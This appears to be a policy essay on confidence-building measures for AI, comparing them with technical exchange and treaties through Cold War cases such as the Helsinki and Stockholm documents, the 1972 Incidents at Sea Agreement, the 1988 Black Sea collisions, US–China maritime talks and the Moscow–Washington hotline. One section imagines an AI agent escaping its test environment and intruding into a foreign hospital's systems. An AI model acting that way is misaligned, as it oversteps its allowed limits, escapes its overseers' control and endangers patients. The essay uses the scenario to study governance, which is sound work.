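# Confidence-Building Measures for AI: Between Technical Exchange and Negotiated Governance

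## What confidence-building measures are and how they differ from technical exchange and treaties

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a limited arrangement between states that lowers the risk of misreadings, accidents and escalation without capping what either side may possess or build. For example, two governments that distrust each other might keep a direct line open, announce large military exercises in advance, or let each other's officers observe them. The standard definition at the United Nations is "planned procedures to prevent hostilities, to avert escalation", to reduce military tension and to build mutual trust. Puscas (2022), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a framing paper for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), adds that such measures do not address the root causes of a conflict and need not limit a country's development or adoption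 of AI.

Confidence-building measures (CBMs) took shape during the Cold War and have only recently been extended to artificial intelligence. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021), a Washington think tank, proposed them as a way for states to keep military AI from drawing them into an unintended war. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to form a bilateral channel for "SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes the channel as a CBM rather than arms control because it does not restrict either country's AI work and has no enforcement or verification.

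Most CBMs belong to one of a handful of kinds, and a single agreement often combines several.

| Kind | What the parties do | Cold War example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Communication | Keep a direct line or a named office ready for urgent messages | The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow |
| Notification | Tell each other about an activity that could look like an attack | Advance notice of large manoeuvres, from 1975 |
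| Information exchange | Hand over facts at regular intervals | Yearly exchanges of military information under the 1990 Vienna Document |
| Rules of conduct | Agree how forces behave when they meet | The 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement |
| Observation | Let the other side watch, or inspect | Foreign observers at military exercises |

The UN's repository of military CBMs divides them slightly differently and includes a category for constraints, meaning things that states promise not to do. Puscas describes this division in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, the longer UNIDIR report that followed under the same title, and observes that states have promoted constraints less often in multilateral talks than measures for transparency or cooperation. AI developers seem to share this preference. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* by Shoker,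 Reddie and colleagues (2023), the proceedings of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, draws its categories from the same UN list but leaves out constraints.

### From Helsinki to Stockholm

The term "confidence-building measures" entered diplomatic language in 1975 at the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), which brought together 35 states, some from each Cold War bloc and some neutral. It arose from the worry that an army gathering tens of thousands of troops for an exercise looks, from across the border, much like an army about to invade.

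Under the CSCE's *Helsinki Final Act* (1975), a state planning a manoeuvre of more than 25,000 troops in Europe would notify all the other participating states at least 21 days ahead, giving its general purpose, the forces taking part and their strength, the area and the expected dates. The Act states that notification "will be given", but also that the measure "rests upon a voluntary basis". Observers came by invitation, and the host decided how many and on what conditions. For smaller manoeuvres and for troop movements, states said only that they "may" give notice. For a country with territory beyond Europe, such as the Soviet Union, the commitment covered only manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of its frontier with another European participant.

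Eleven years later the same 35 states closed most of these gaps in the CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986). It doubled the notice period to 42 days, lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops or 300 battle tanks, and required hosts to invite observers from every participating state to the larger exercises. The bigger change was that a state that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection. The other state had to reply within 24 hours and admit inspectors within 36 hours of the request, even if the two disagreed about whether the reasons were good enough. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country, and sensitive installations stayed off limits. Even so, the Soviet Union had never before accepted automatic foreign inspection of its conventional forces deep inside its territory, according to the Los Angeles Times'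 *Europe Security Pact Approved* (1986).

The Stockholm measures also included constraints. States agreed not to hold exercises of more than 40,000 troops unless they had listed them in a calendar the previous November, and they had to announce exercises of more than 75,000 troops a year before that. A government could satisfy both rules by planning ahead and telling the others, without giving up any troops or tanks.

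*Accord at Stockholm*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, said that under the agreement no state could mass forces, for whatever purpose, without prompt accountability and mandatory inspection. When states announce every large exercise six weeks ahead, a large unannounced concentration of troops is alarming in itself. War on the Rocks similarly argues that CBMs in general are unlikely to deter an aggressor but can give others early warning when a state departs from expected behaviour.

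### An AI agent in a foreign computer system

Suppose a company in one country is testing an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision. The agent breaks out of its test environment and enters a hospital's computer system in a rival country. The rival government sees an intrusion from abroad but cannot tell at first whether it is an accident, a crime or an act of state.

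Experts from the two countries could compare research on how agents escape from test environments and which barriers have held. This is technical exchange, the sharing of findings and methods with no commitment by any government to act on them. The participants need permission to talk but no authority to bind anyone. They choose what to disclose, and the only verification is that others can try to reproduce their results. Shoker and colleagues explain that even competitors can do this because safety research and performance research are separate enough for a laboratory to share the first and withhold the second. The separation is less clear in the case of the escaped agent, because a detailed account of how it broke out also shows how to break in. Better barriers might prevent the next intrusion, but the exchange does not help the hospital's government on the night an intrusion happens.

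Under a CBM, the two governments would agree in advance that when an agent from one country enters systems in the other, the first warns the second. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* described a similar American proposal from September 2026, which might cover an autonomous system's action that the other side could misinterpret as an attack. This arrangement requires more authority than a workshop does, because officials need standing power to send and answer warnings. It also requires a government to make the awkward disclosure that one of its own companies lost control of its system.

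The Helsinki states gave notice of military manoeuvres, which a general staff knows about months ahead, but a government may be the last to hear about a company's runaway agent. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group named unauthorized access by an autonomous agent as a likely trigger for notice. He added that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a notification threshold, meaning how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Even a modest promise to notify another country therefore depends on a fairly firm domestic reporting rule. Verification can stay light. The hospital's own logs would show whether a warning matched the intrusion, though they would not reveal a missing warning if the hospital had failed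 to notice the intrusion.

Under negotiated governance, the two states would settle which agents anyone may run, and under what containment, through binding or detailed rules on limits, standards, verification or enforcement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes CBMs, which reduce risk through transparency and cooperation, from arms control, which reduces it through agreed limits and reductions. Governments must be able to impose such limits on their own companies, and each side needs proof that the other is complying, because a state that holds back while its rival cheats may lose something it cannot recover. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which models AI institutions on nuclear ones, draws on the US–Russian START treaties on strategic nuclear weapons. It suggests that rivals with little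 trust may need similar measures, from intensive monitoring with purpose-built, privacy-preserving hardware to outside auditors. To check a limit on agents, inspectors would have to learn a lot about the models and the computers running them, which is the information that competitors guard most closely.

The boundaries between CBMs, technical exchange and treaties are less clear than the example suggests. Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* uses "governance" more broadly and counts CBMs among its tools. Some authors treat CBMs as the first stage of a treaty process. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a hypothetical path that starts with transparency and confidence-building between Washington and Beijing, including a pledge not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as health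 care networks. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that rivals tell each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their internal systems have become, partly to prepare for mutual verification later. The content of that proposal would make it a CBM, since it sets no limits, but it involves far more disclosure than a warning about a single escaped agent.

### Who does the talking

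Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials, such as the September 2026 meeting between US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, where the American side proposed the incident mechanism. Track 1.5 talks include both officials and outside experts, and Track 2 talks include only outside experts. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* includes a participant's account of US–Chinese Track 2 dialogues, which scientists, researchers and policy experts have held quietly for several years. Their topics include loss of control over AI systems, clarifying terms, and CBMs themselves.

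Participants in a Track 2 meeting can conduct a complete technical exchange or draft a notification arrangement, including the form. They cannot oblige an official to send the form, so a CBM between states eventually has to pass through Track 1. The 2023 workshop included people from government, AI companies, universities and civil society, but Shoker and colleagues note that the claims in the proceedings do not represent the views of any author's organization. Official talks do not guarantee a commitment either. The American account of the September 2026 summit describes the new US–China dialogue as a place to "exchange views on risks and benefits", which officials can do without committing to anything.

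### The appeal to organizers, and the doubt

Anyone who convenes rivals for a few days to discuss AI wants a result. An exchange of research is easy to arrange but binds no government. A treaty looks out of reach for now. New START, the last of the START treaties, expired in February 2026, and according to War on the Rocks, great powers have little appetite for new arms control. CBMs seem to offer a result on terms the parties will accept. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) recommended that the two leaders discuss military AI because they could agree to prevent accidents without placing unrealistic constraints on innovation. Shoker and colleagues add that involving fewer parties reduces the time and money spent on bargaining, that voluntary measures attract governments that would not stake their credibility on a treaty, and that the parties can start small and change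 a measure as the technology changes.

States can also support CBMs while wanting opposite things. Puscas recounts that in the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, Pakistan and the Non-Aligned Movement insisted that CBMs must not replace a legally binding instrument, while the United Kingdom argued that such an instrument could not by itself reduce risk and build confidence. Both camps favoured CBMs. This helps organizers, but agreement on a CBM is little evidence that the parties agree on where it should lead.

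The same looseness makes CBMs easy to drop. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, the successor to the Helsinki and Stockholm measures. Puscas lists selective implementation and deception among the common failings of CBMs. CBMs are also supposed to create trust, but they may require it too. In The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, George Chen of the advisory firm The Asia Group expected substance from the US–China talks "only after mutual trust is built". The hotline between Moscow and Washington is a partial counterexample, since the two governments set it up in 1963 when they had very little trust in each other.

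CBMs vary in how binding they are and how much negotiation they require. War on the Rocks defines them as voluntary and non-binding, which fits most of them. But Shoker and colleagues' historical examples include the exchanges of data on troop movements that the Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe made mandatory, and the CSCE states declared the measures they adopted in Stockholm "politically binding", a firm public commitment short of a treaty. Whatever their legal form, CBMs differ from arms control because they do not cap capabilities. They can still require long negotiations. The CSCE states negotiated from January 1984 to September 1986 before agreeing to inspection on demand, and a dispute over the purpose of the conference dominated the first eighteen months.

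It is unclear whether a meeting on AI can produce such an arrangement without the negotiation its organizers hope to avoid. Helsinki set 21 days' notice for military exercises of more than 25,000 troops. Stockholm changed the terms to 42 days and 13,000 troops, and gave inspectors entry within 36 hours. An arrangement covering the escaped agent would similarly need to specify how serious an intrusion must be to require a warning, how soon the warning must go out, and which office has to reply. Bessent told reporters on 20 September 2026 that Washington had proposed a notification system to Beijing, but he did not elaborate on how it would work, The Straits Times reported.

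## The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA) sets rules for how American and Soviet (now Russian) warships and military aircraft behave when they meet on or over the high seas. Captains must keep clear of each other and signal what they intend to do, and admirals from both sides meet once a year to review the encounters that went wrong. Few CBMs have been tested for so long. The two navies were still holding the annual meeting in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

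### Collisions, and a slow start to talks

In the 1950s the dangerous encounters were mostly in the air. American planes looking for radars flew along the Soviet border, and sometimes across it, and more than a hundred airmen died. McKinney (2019) recounts the background to the agreement in a review of *Incidents at Sea*, a history by David Winkler, a former US Navy commander. Satellites took over much of the reconnaissance after 1960, and the danger moved to the sea. Soviet spy ships disguised as trawlers manoeuvred aggressively around American vessels and sometimes hit them, but they were unarmed, so a crash was unlikely to become a battle. As the Soviet fleet grew in the later 1960s, its warships began doing the same. In 1967 ships of the two navies rubbed hulls in the Sea of Japan. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, mentions two further serious collisions between Soviet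 warships and US destroyers, in April 1970 and October 1971.

The United States proposed talks in the spring of 1968, after what the U.S. Naval Institute describes as several collisions, unsafe flybys and accidents. The Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, and the delegations met in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington in May 1972. John Warner, then Under Secretary of the Navy and soon to be Secretary, led the American side. Smith counts two nine-day sessions and thinks the talks went quickly because naval staffs kept them practical and away from political attention. McKinney writes that the Soviets welcomed the talks, apparently because they feared that their own young and inexperienced officers might rashly start a superpower confrontation.

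The American government spent much longer negotiating internally than the eighteen days it spent at the table with the Soviets. In *National Security Study Memorandum 119* (1971), issued eight months before the first session, the National Security Council ordered the State Department, the Pentagon, the CIA and the Joint Chiefs of Staff to study the military and intelligence factors and draw up a negotiating plan. At the end of the first session, the heads of the two delegations signed a provisional understanding that covered all the main American aims. White House memos collected in *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks* (Sonnenfeldt, 1971) attribute this partly to Soviet willingness to postpone the issue of aircraft flying close to other aircraft, which Warner had no authority to discuss. Warner expected the Soviets to withhold final approval until a second round had dealt with it.

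A second round of talks required another study. In *National Security Study Memorandum 140*, Kissinger (1971) gave the agencies less than a month to assess its risks and asked whether the result should be an understanding between the two navies or an agreement between governments. President Nixon's coming visit to Moscow made the talks urgent, and Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet Navy, signed an agreement between governments there on 25 May 1972.

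The negotiators reached agreement partly by leaving things out. Smith notes that, at American insistence, the agreement has no rules for submarines operating against other submarines. It covers submarines only on the surface, probably because a rule about submerged ones would have required each side to reveal where they were. It also does not apply in territorial waters, an omission that mattered a great deal in the 1980s. Its rule for ships that shadow each other sets no minimum distance. Raynova (2016), in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex*, quotes the requirement that a shadowing ship "stay at a distance which avoids the risk of collision", which leaves the captain to judge the distance.

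### What the text requires

The main provisions, as the Federation of American Scientists and Raynova summarize them, fit in a short table.

| Situation | What the two sides must do |
| --- | --- |
| Ships near each other | Follow the international collision rules and remain well clear |
| Formations | Avoid manoeuvres that hinder the other side's formation |
| Busy waters | Avoid manoeuvres in heavy traffic where recognized traffic separation schemes apply |
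| Surveillance | Keep a safe distance, and do not embarrass or endanger the ship being watched |
| Simulated attacks | Do not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side, launch objects towards its ships or light up their bridges |
| Signals | Use accepted international signals when manoeuvring close together, and warn ships when submarines are exercising nearby |
| Aircraft | Approach with the greatest caution, with no mock attacks, no aerobatics over ships and no dropping of hazardous objects near them |
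| Dangerous activities | Give notice, as a rule three to five days ahead |
| Incidents | Exchange information through the naval attachés in the two capitals |
| Review | Meet every year to discuss how the agreement is working |

Much of this repeats the international collision rules, which already governed how ships pass each other safely and which the agreement requires the two navies to obey. But those rules do not fully account for a ship whose job is to follow another, as the U.S. Navy's instructions to commanders, *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), point out. There were also no internationally recognized rules for military aircraft approaching ships or each other. The agreement filled those gaps. Britain's own agreement with Moscow, published by the FCDO (1987), required a shadowing ship to take "positive early action"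 so as not to endanger the ship it was watching, which still calls for judgment but makes the shadowing ship responsible for avoiding danger.

The ban on simulated attacks reduces the risk that a crew will mistake practice for a real attack. A crew that sees a gun swing towards it cannot tell the difference until it is too late to respond. If neither navy aims weapons at the other for practice, a captain has less reason to fire first out of fear, and an aimed weapon is stronger evidence of a real threat than it was before. The advance notice of exercises under the Helsinki and Stockholm documents worked in a similar way on land.

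The two navies agreed on a code of supplementary signals in 1974. Officers can send these signals by flag, flashing light or radio, and first send the group "YV1" to show that they are using this code and not the general international one. On the radio, ships call each other "U.S. WARSHIP" and "RUSSIAN WARSHIP". The 1972 agreement, which the two governments amended in 1973 and 1998, also prohibits harmful use of lasers and deliberate interference with communications. Proposals for military AI would extend rules like these to uncrewed vessels.

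The first annual review, held in Washington, produced the 1973 amendment. Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel, who led the American delegation, told his officers to take no interest in secrets, to listen as much as they talked and to admit that the Russians could be right. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) describes how the airline lost the Soviet delegation's luggage. When Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev demanded to know where it was, Weinel told him, falsely, that the Americans had not finished searching it. Alekseyev then praised Weinel's honesty around Washington.

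The review produced a protocol, signed on 22 May 1973, in which each side promised not to make simulated attacks on the other's non-military ships. Both governments had to inform merchant ships about the agreement, but the ships took on no duties. The extension was easy because only the navies, which follow orders, had to change their behaviour. A promise that covers only a government's own forces would not apply to a company's escaped AI agent.

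### From the Barents Sea to a meeting in Moscow

Under the Navy's 2008 instructions, after an encounter a ship promptly reports the positions, courses and speeds of everyone involved and the signals they exchanged. The Chief of Naval Operations, the head of the US Navy, can use that report to talk to the Russian naval attaché shortly afterwards. A detailed written account follows within 15 working days, with a chronology, a reconstruction on a chart and, ideally, narrated video, described as "by far the most convincing evidence of a violation". The video should show part of the reporting ship in the foreground for perspective, and close-ups taken for intelligence purposes are much less useful. The same reporting rules apply when the Russians accuse an American ship. The Navy keeps the evidence until the annual review. Conversations with the attaché are explicitly not diplomatic protests,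 which go through diplomats.

This procedure faced a political crisis in the spring of 1980. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan the previous December, and the landing ship USS Harlan County was in the Barents Sea monitoring Soviet anti-submarine exercises. The United States claimed that Soviet ships and aircraft broke the agreement six times between 11 and 18 April, and Navy officials in Washington complained to the Soviet naval attaché, Rear Admiral Sakulkin. Two more incidents followed, on 20 and 26 April. The annual review was due to open in Moscow on 12 May.

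Admiral Thomas Hayward, the Chief of Naval Operations, considered postponing the review meeting. Civilian officials at the Pentagon had already thought about delaying it or moving it to a neutral city such as Vienna because of Afghanistan. On 29 April a senior admiral asked them to approve a ninety-day postponement if Hayward wanted one. According to *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022), a legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, talked them out of it. He argued that the Soviets could treat a postponement as a breach and demand to renegotiate the agreement. He also argued that the review was the place to seek redress for violations, and the Navy now had violations to raise. Two weeks later the American delegation was in Moscow discussing the Harlan County.

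The Americans showed their displeasure by refusing the lavish social programme outside the capital. This annoyed their Soviet hosts, who kept pointing out that it was not the Soviet Navy that had invaded Afghanistan. The Soviet delegation had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 it was taken to the Smithsonian and a home and garden store in Virginia. The meetings continued through 1983 with reduced social programmes, and Winkler describes them as cordial. He does not record how the Soviet officers answered the charges about the Harlan County, so the case is better evidence that the procedure could continue through a bad year than that it produced an admission or an apology.

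### Did the agreement reduce incidents?

Most people who have written about the agreement think it worked. Sean Lynn-Jones called his 1985 article in *International Security* "A Quiet Success for Arms Control". Winkler writes that the number of incidents "dropped off substantially" in the first decade. The Federation of American Scientists quotes John Lehman, then Secretary of the Navy, as saying in 1985 that their frequency was "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s". Neither Winkler's article nor Lehman's remark includes a figure. In *Incidents at Sea*, another review of Winkler's book, Bogart mentions that the book lists some 250 adversarial encounters, but a list of known clashes does not provide yearly rates before and after 1972.

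Even a yearly count of incidents would be hard to interpret, because the agreement gave officers a forum for complaints and therefore a reason to report close passes they might previously have ignored. That would tend to raise the count in later years, so it would not explain a recorded fall. The one-sided testimony is a bigger problem. McKinney complains that Winkler, although fair-minded, interviewed almost every important American but used virtually no Russian sources, so it remains unclear whether Soviet officers thought the Americans were usually at fault.

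If incidents did fall a lot, the cause could have been détente, the general thaw in relations in the early 1970s, rather than the agreement. The agreement was itself signed at a summit meant to celebrate better relations. The 1980s provide a rough test because the thaw was over by then. The eight incidents around the Harlan County in April 1980 suggest that politics did affect behaviour at sea. But in 1985, after five years of bad relations, Lehman was still describing a much lower level of incidents.

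The most useful case came in September 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 and Soviet naval vessels interfered with American and Japanese recovery operations. The United States protested through the agreement's procedure. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, summed up the message as "if the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out", and said that the Soviets stopped. Another American admiral recalled that at the 1984 review the Soviets discussed their conduct openly and tried hard to save the agreement. Détente had ended by then, so it is unlikely to explain their cooperation.

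Changes in where ships and planes went are harder to rule out. The decline in deadly spy flights after 1960 shows that new technology can reduce clashes without an agreement. By 1980 the Soviet Navy was concentrating on protecting its missile submarines close to home, which may have led to fewer encounters in the open ocean. The number of incidents per encounter would help separate the effect of the rules from the effect of deployments, but it cannot be calculated from the totals that Lehman and Winkler had in mind.

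So the overall decline is fairly weak evidence, and particular practices that changed after a complaint deserve more weight. Lehman described some at a news conference in 1983. When a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next annual meeting, "and those practices stopped". The Soviets objected to the way American aircraft joined up with their bombers near US exercises, and the Americans changed their procedures. Lehman gave no list that others could check, but he was serving in the Reagan administration, which had little reason to flatter the Soviet Navy, and he volunteered that his own side had needed correcting too.

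Captain Edward Melanson, a veteran of the American delegation, thought that the US Navy valued the agreement as a technical one, while the Soviet Navy valued it because dealing directly with the US Navy set it apart from the other Soviet services. An AI arrangement would probably also need an office in each capital that would itself lose something if the arrangement collapsed, and it isn't obvious which office that would be.

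Other countries copied the agreement. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral Military Agreements Between NATO Member States and the Soviet Union* lists versions between the Soviet Union and Greece, Portugal and Turkey, among others. The agreements did not end dangerous flying. In April 2016, Russian attack aircraft repeatedly buzzed the destroyer USS Donald Cook in the Baltic, once coming within an estimated 30 feet (Stars and Stripes, 2016). Two months later, the United States and Russia met in Naples and reaffirmed their agreement.

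### The Black Sea, 1986 and 1988

The most famous collisions of the agreement's lifetime were deliberate and happened in waters where it did not apply. They grew out of a legal dispute over innocent passage, the right of a foreign ship to cross a country's territorial sea so long as it does not threaten that country's peace or security. The Soviet Union claimed a territorial sea of 12 nautical miles. Its 1983 rules allowed foreign warships to cross it only on certain routes in the Baltic, the Sea of Okhotsk and the Sea of Japan, and there were none in the Black Sea. The United States held that warships needed no permission, and since 1979 it had sent ships under its Freedom of Navigation programme into waters where it thought a coastal state was claiming too much. The reasoning, as Aceves (1993) explains in *Diplomacy at Sea*, was that a state that does not contest such claims may lose its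 rights.

Encounters in the Black Sea had been getting rougher. In February 1984 Soviet aircraft fired cannon rounds into the wake of the destroyer USS David R. Ray, and a helicopter came within thirty feet of its deck. American officials called this a violation of the spirit of the Incidents at Sea Agreement. In March 1986 the cruiser USS Yorktown and the destroyer USS Caron sailed within six miles of the Crimean coast and stayed in Soviet waters for about two hours. The crew of a Soviet frigate told them to leave, and the Soviet command put its Black Sea air and naval forces on combat readiness. The ships did not collide that time, but the head of the Soviet Navy later suggested that the Americans might have been attacked if they had stayed longer.

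On 12 February 1988 the same two American ships returned. A Soviet frigate warned the Caron by radio that its "extreme measure is to strike your ship with one of ours". The Caron replied that it was engaged in innocent passage. The frigate Bezzavetny gave the Yorktown a similar warning, then seven minutes later pulled alongside at less than fifty feet and turned into it. A smaller frigate struck the Caron at about the same time. The collisions caused minor damage to the Yorktown's hull, damaged two of its missile canisters and scraped some of the Caron's paint. Nobody reported injuries. Soviet officers later recalled American sailors smiling, waving and taking pictures, with the Yorktown's captain on the bridge in parade uniform.

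The collisions took place between 10 and 11 miles from the coast, inside the territorial sea, while the 1972 rules covered only the waters beyond it. But a wider agreement probably would not have prevented them, because rules meant to prevent misunderstandings do little to stop deliberate collisions. Neither side misunderstood the other. The Soviet crews radioed exactly what they were going to do, and then did it. The CIA judged that the decision had probably been made at the highest political level, by leaders who may have seen minor collisions as "a firm but measured response".

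The dispute was partly about one sentence in the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. In English, a coastal state may require foreign ships to use particular sea lanes "where necessary having regard to the safety of navigation". The State Department later discovered that the Russian text allows this "in the event of necessity and with regard to the safety of navigation". The English wording permits the restriction only for navigational safety, while the Russian wording left room for other kinds of necessity, such as national security.

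After the collisions, the two governments opened two sets of talks. In one, military officers worked on an Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities, modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement. They met six times between October 1988 and May 1989, and the two sides signed the agreement in June. It covered encounters on land and in territorial waters, including accidental border crossings, hazardous lasers and interference with command networks. It expressly left navigation rights unchanged, so the cause of the Black Sea collisions remained unresolved.

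Legal experts handled the rules on innocent passage separately. On 23 September 1989, at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, Secretary of State James Baker and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze signed a joint statement adopting a uniform interpretation of them. The two governments agreed that all ships, including warships, have the right of innocent passage without giving notice or asking permission, and that the list of activities in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea that make a passage "not innocent" is complete. A coastal state that doubts a ship's passage is innocent must tell the ship why and give it a chance to explain its intentions or correct its conduct. If a warship breaks the rules and ignores a request to comply, the coastal state may order it out, and it must leave immediately. The two sides would settle remaining disputes through diplomatic or other agreed channels.

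Five days later the State Department told its embassies that the United States had assured the Soviets it had no further reason to send Freedom of Navigation missions into their territorial sea. According to Aceves, American warships made no further incursions there. He counts the operations as a success and cites the State Department's view that the Soviets negotiated seriously only after February 1988. McKinney describes the result as an implicit trade in which the Soviets acknowledged the right and the Americans stopped demonstrating it.

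The annual naval review seems to have helped even though the agreement did not cover the dispute. When a Soviet admiral protested at the 1988 meeting that the operations were "unnecessarily provocative", the American representative, Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, agreed and afterwards recommended that the United States back off. But he could only recommend this. To end the practice, the governments had to negotiate what the law meant, and the Soviet Union had to change its domestic rules.

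### The US–China agreement of 1998

The United States and China took these steps in the opposite order, starting with consultation. In January 1998 their defence ministries signed an agreement on "establishing a consultation mechanism to strengthen military maritime safety", according to the full title given in the Federation of American Scientists' *Incidents at Sea Agreements*. The agreement, usually called the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, set up meetings but had no rules of conduct like those of 1972, so officers discussing an encounter had no agreed text to measure it against.

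They got one sixteen years later. In April 2014 the navies of the Western Pacific Naval Symposium, including the American and Chinese navies, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, a voluntary set of signals and safety procedures. In November 2014 the two defence ministries agreed on their own Rules of Behavior for Safety of Air and Maritime Encounters, and from then on the consultations had specific rules to review.

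Some American officers wanted to go further. Jones (2019), a surface-warfare officer then at CNAS, argued for re-signing the 1998 agreement as one between governments, like the 1972 agreement. Kissinger had put the same choice to his agencies in 1971. UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* argues against a US-China version of INCSEA on three grounds: it would cast the relationship as a new Cold War, China's conduct in the South China Sea goes against the spirit of such an agreement, and existing collision rules and regional arrangements make new measures unnecessary. The last argument is not very convincing, because the US Navy itself says that the collision rules do not fully cover surveillance. The argument about conduct is stronger, but the Soviet Navy also behaved badly before 1972, and its behaviour was the reason for the talks.

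It is hard to know whether a government-level agreement would have been sturdier. Beijing suspended the consultations in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. In 1980 the Americans had been tempted to do much the same over Afghanistan. They held back partly because a missed review might have let the Soviets claim a breach, and partly because they had complaints they wanted heard. Beijing apparently valued the suspension as a signal more than the meetings it gave up. Governments can easily cancel regular meetings to show anger, which is a risk for any AI arrangement that consists mainly of talks.

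The talks have since become routine again. The two militaries held a working group in Hawaii in May 2026 and another in Shanghai in November, together with the annual meeting. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reported that in Shanghai they reviewed how both sides had applied the rules of behavior over the year and chose topics for 2027. Its report, which relies on a Chinese navy statement, mentions no specific encounter and no practice that either side agreed to change.

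## Crisis hotlines between Washington, Moscow and Beijing

Hotlines are meant for use during a crisis, unlike annual reviews such as those of the American and Soviet navies, which deal with past encounters. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* describes a hotline as a quick link between heads of state. Washington and Moscow opened the first one in 1963 and later added a system of routine notices that carries far more traffic. Washington and Beijing have had direct lines since 1998, but Beijing has sometimes declined to use them when relations were at their worst.

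### A teletype, not a telephone

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a message could take up to 12 hours to travel between Moscow and Washington, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone*. The Soviet embassy in Washington gave its cables to a telegraph messenger, and Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin later recalled that his staff could only pray the man would not stop on the way to chat with a girl. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) repeats this story to explain why both governments wanted something faster. President Kennedy's advisers also had to make sense of contradictory letters from the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, according to *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020). The delays made this harder because a letter could be out of date before anyone answered it.

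The idea of a direct link was older than the crisis. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, and Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade* magazine, suggested it to American officials in 1958. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) reports that Washington formally proposed a link in April 1962 and Moscow included one in a draft treaty that June, but the talks then stalled. The talks moved quickly after the crisis. The United States presented a working paper in December, and the two governments signed a memorandum in Geneva on 20 June 1963. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation notes that the two sides singled out communication as common ground because wider disarmament talks had stalled many times. Kennedy (1963) called the result "a limited but practical step forward" and hoped that broader measures would follow.

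The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (Federation of American Scientists, 1963) committed each government to keep the link working continuously and to deliver messages promptly to its leader. Washington would write in English and Moscow in Russian. Each side gave the other four sets of teletype machines, which print what a distant operator types, so that both capitals could print both alphabets. Each also prepared the coding tapes for its own messages and handed them to the other's embassy. The wire ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier (Aerospace Corporation, 2021).

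*The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012) points out that the red telephone shown in films never existed. The two governments chose text because a hasty decision, emotional outburst, awkward phrase or mistranslation during a phone call might have made war more likely. Simon and Simon explain that a written message gave leaders more time to consider their reply. Each side also wrote in its own language, so the recipient handled the translation and could check a doubtful word against the original. Secrecy was another reason. The historian Bernd Greiner says in DW's *Ukraine war* that nobody could tap the telex as they could a telephone, although this security presumably came more from the coding equipment than from the telex machine.

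Washington sent the first test message on 30 August 1963, a sentence that used every letter of the English alphabet. After that, each side tested the hotline every hour, according to a history on this.kiji.is. Hourly tests keep operators on duty day and night and reveal a broken cable before a leader needs the line. The two governments later replaced the telegraph cables with a satellite circuit and added fax and then email.

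### The Six-Day War

The first substantive messages came in June 1967, when Israel went to war with its Arab neighbours. The Soviet Union was arming Egypt and Syria and suspected the United States of colluding with Israel. Premier Alexei Kosygin's first message reached Washington at 7:59 on the morning of 5 June, and the line carried 20 messages before the war ended on 10 June, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*.

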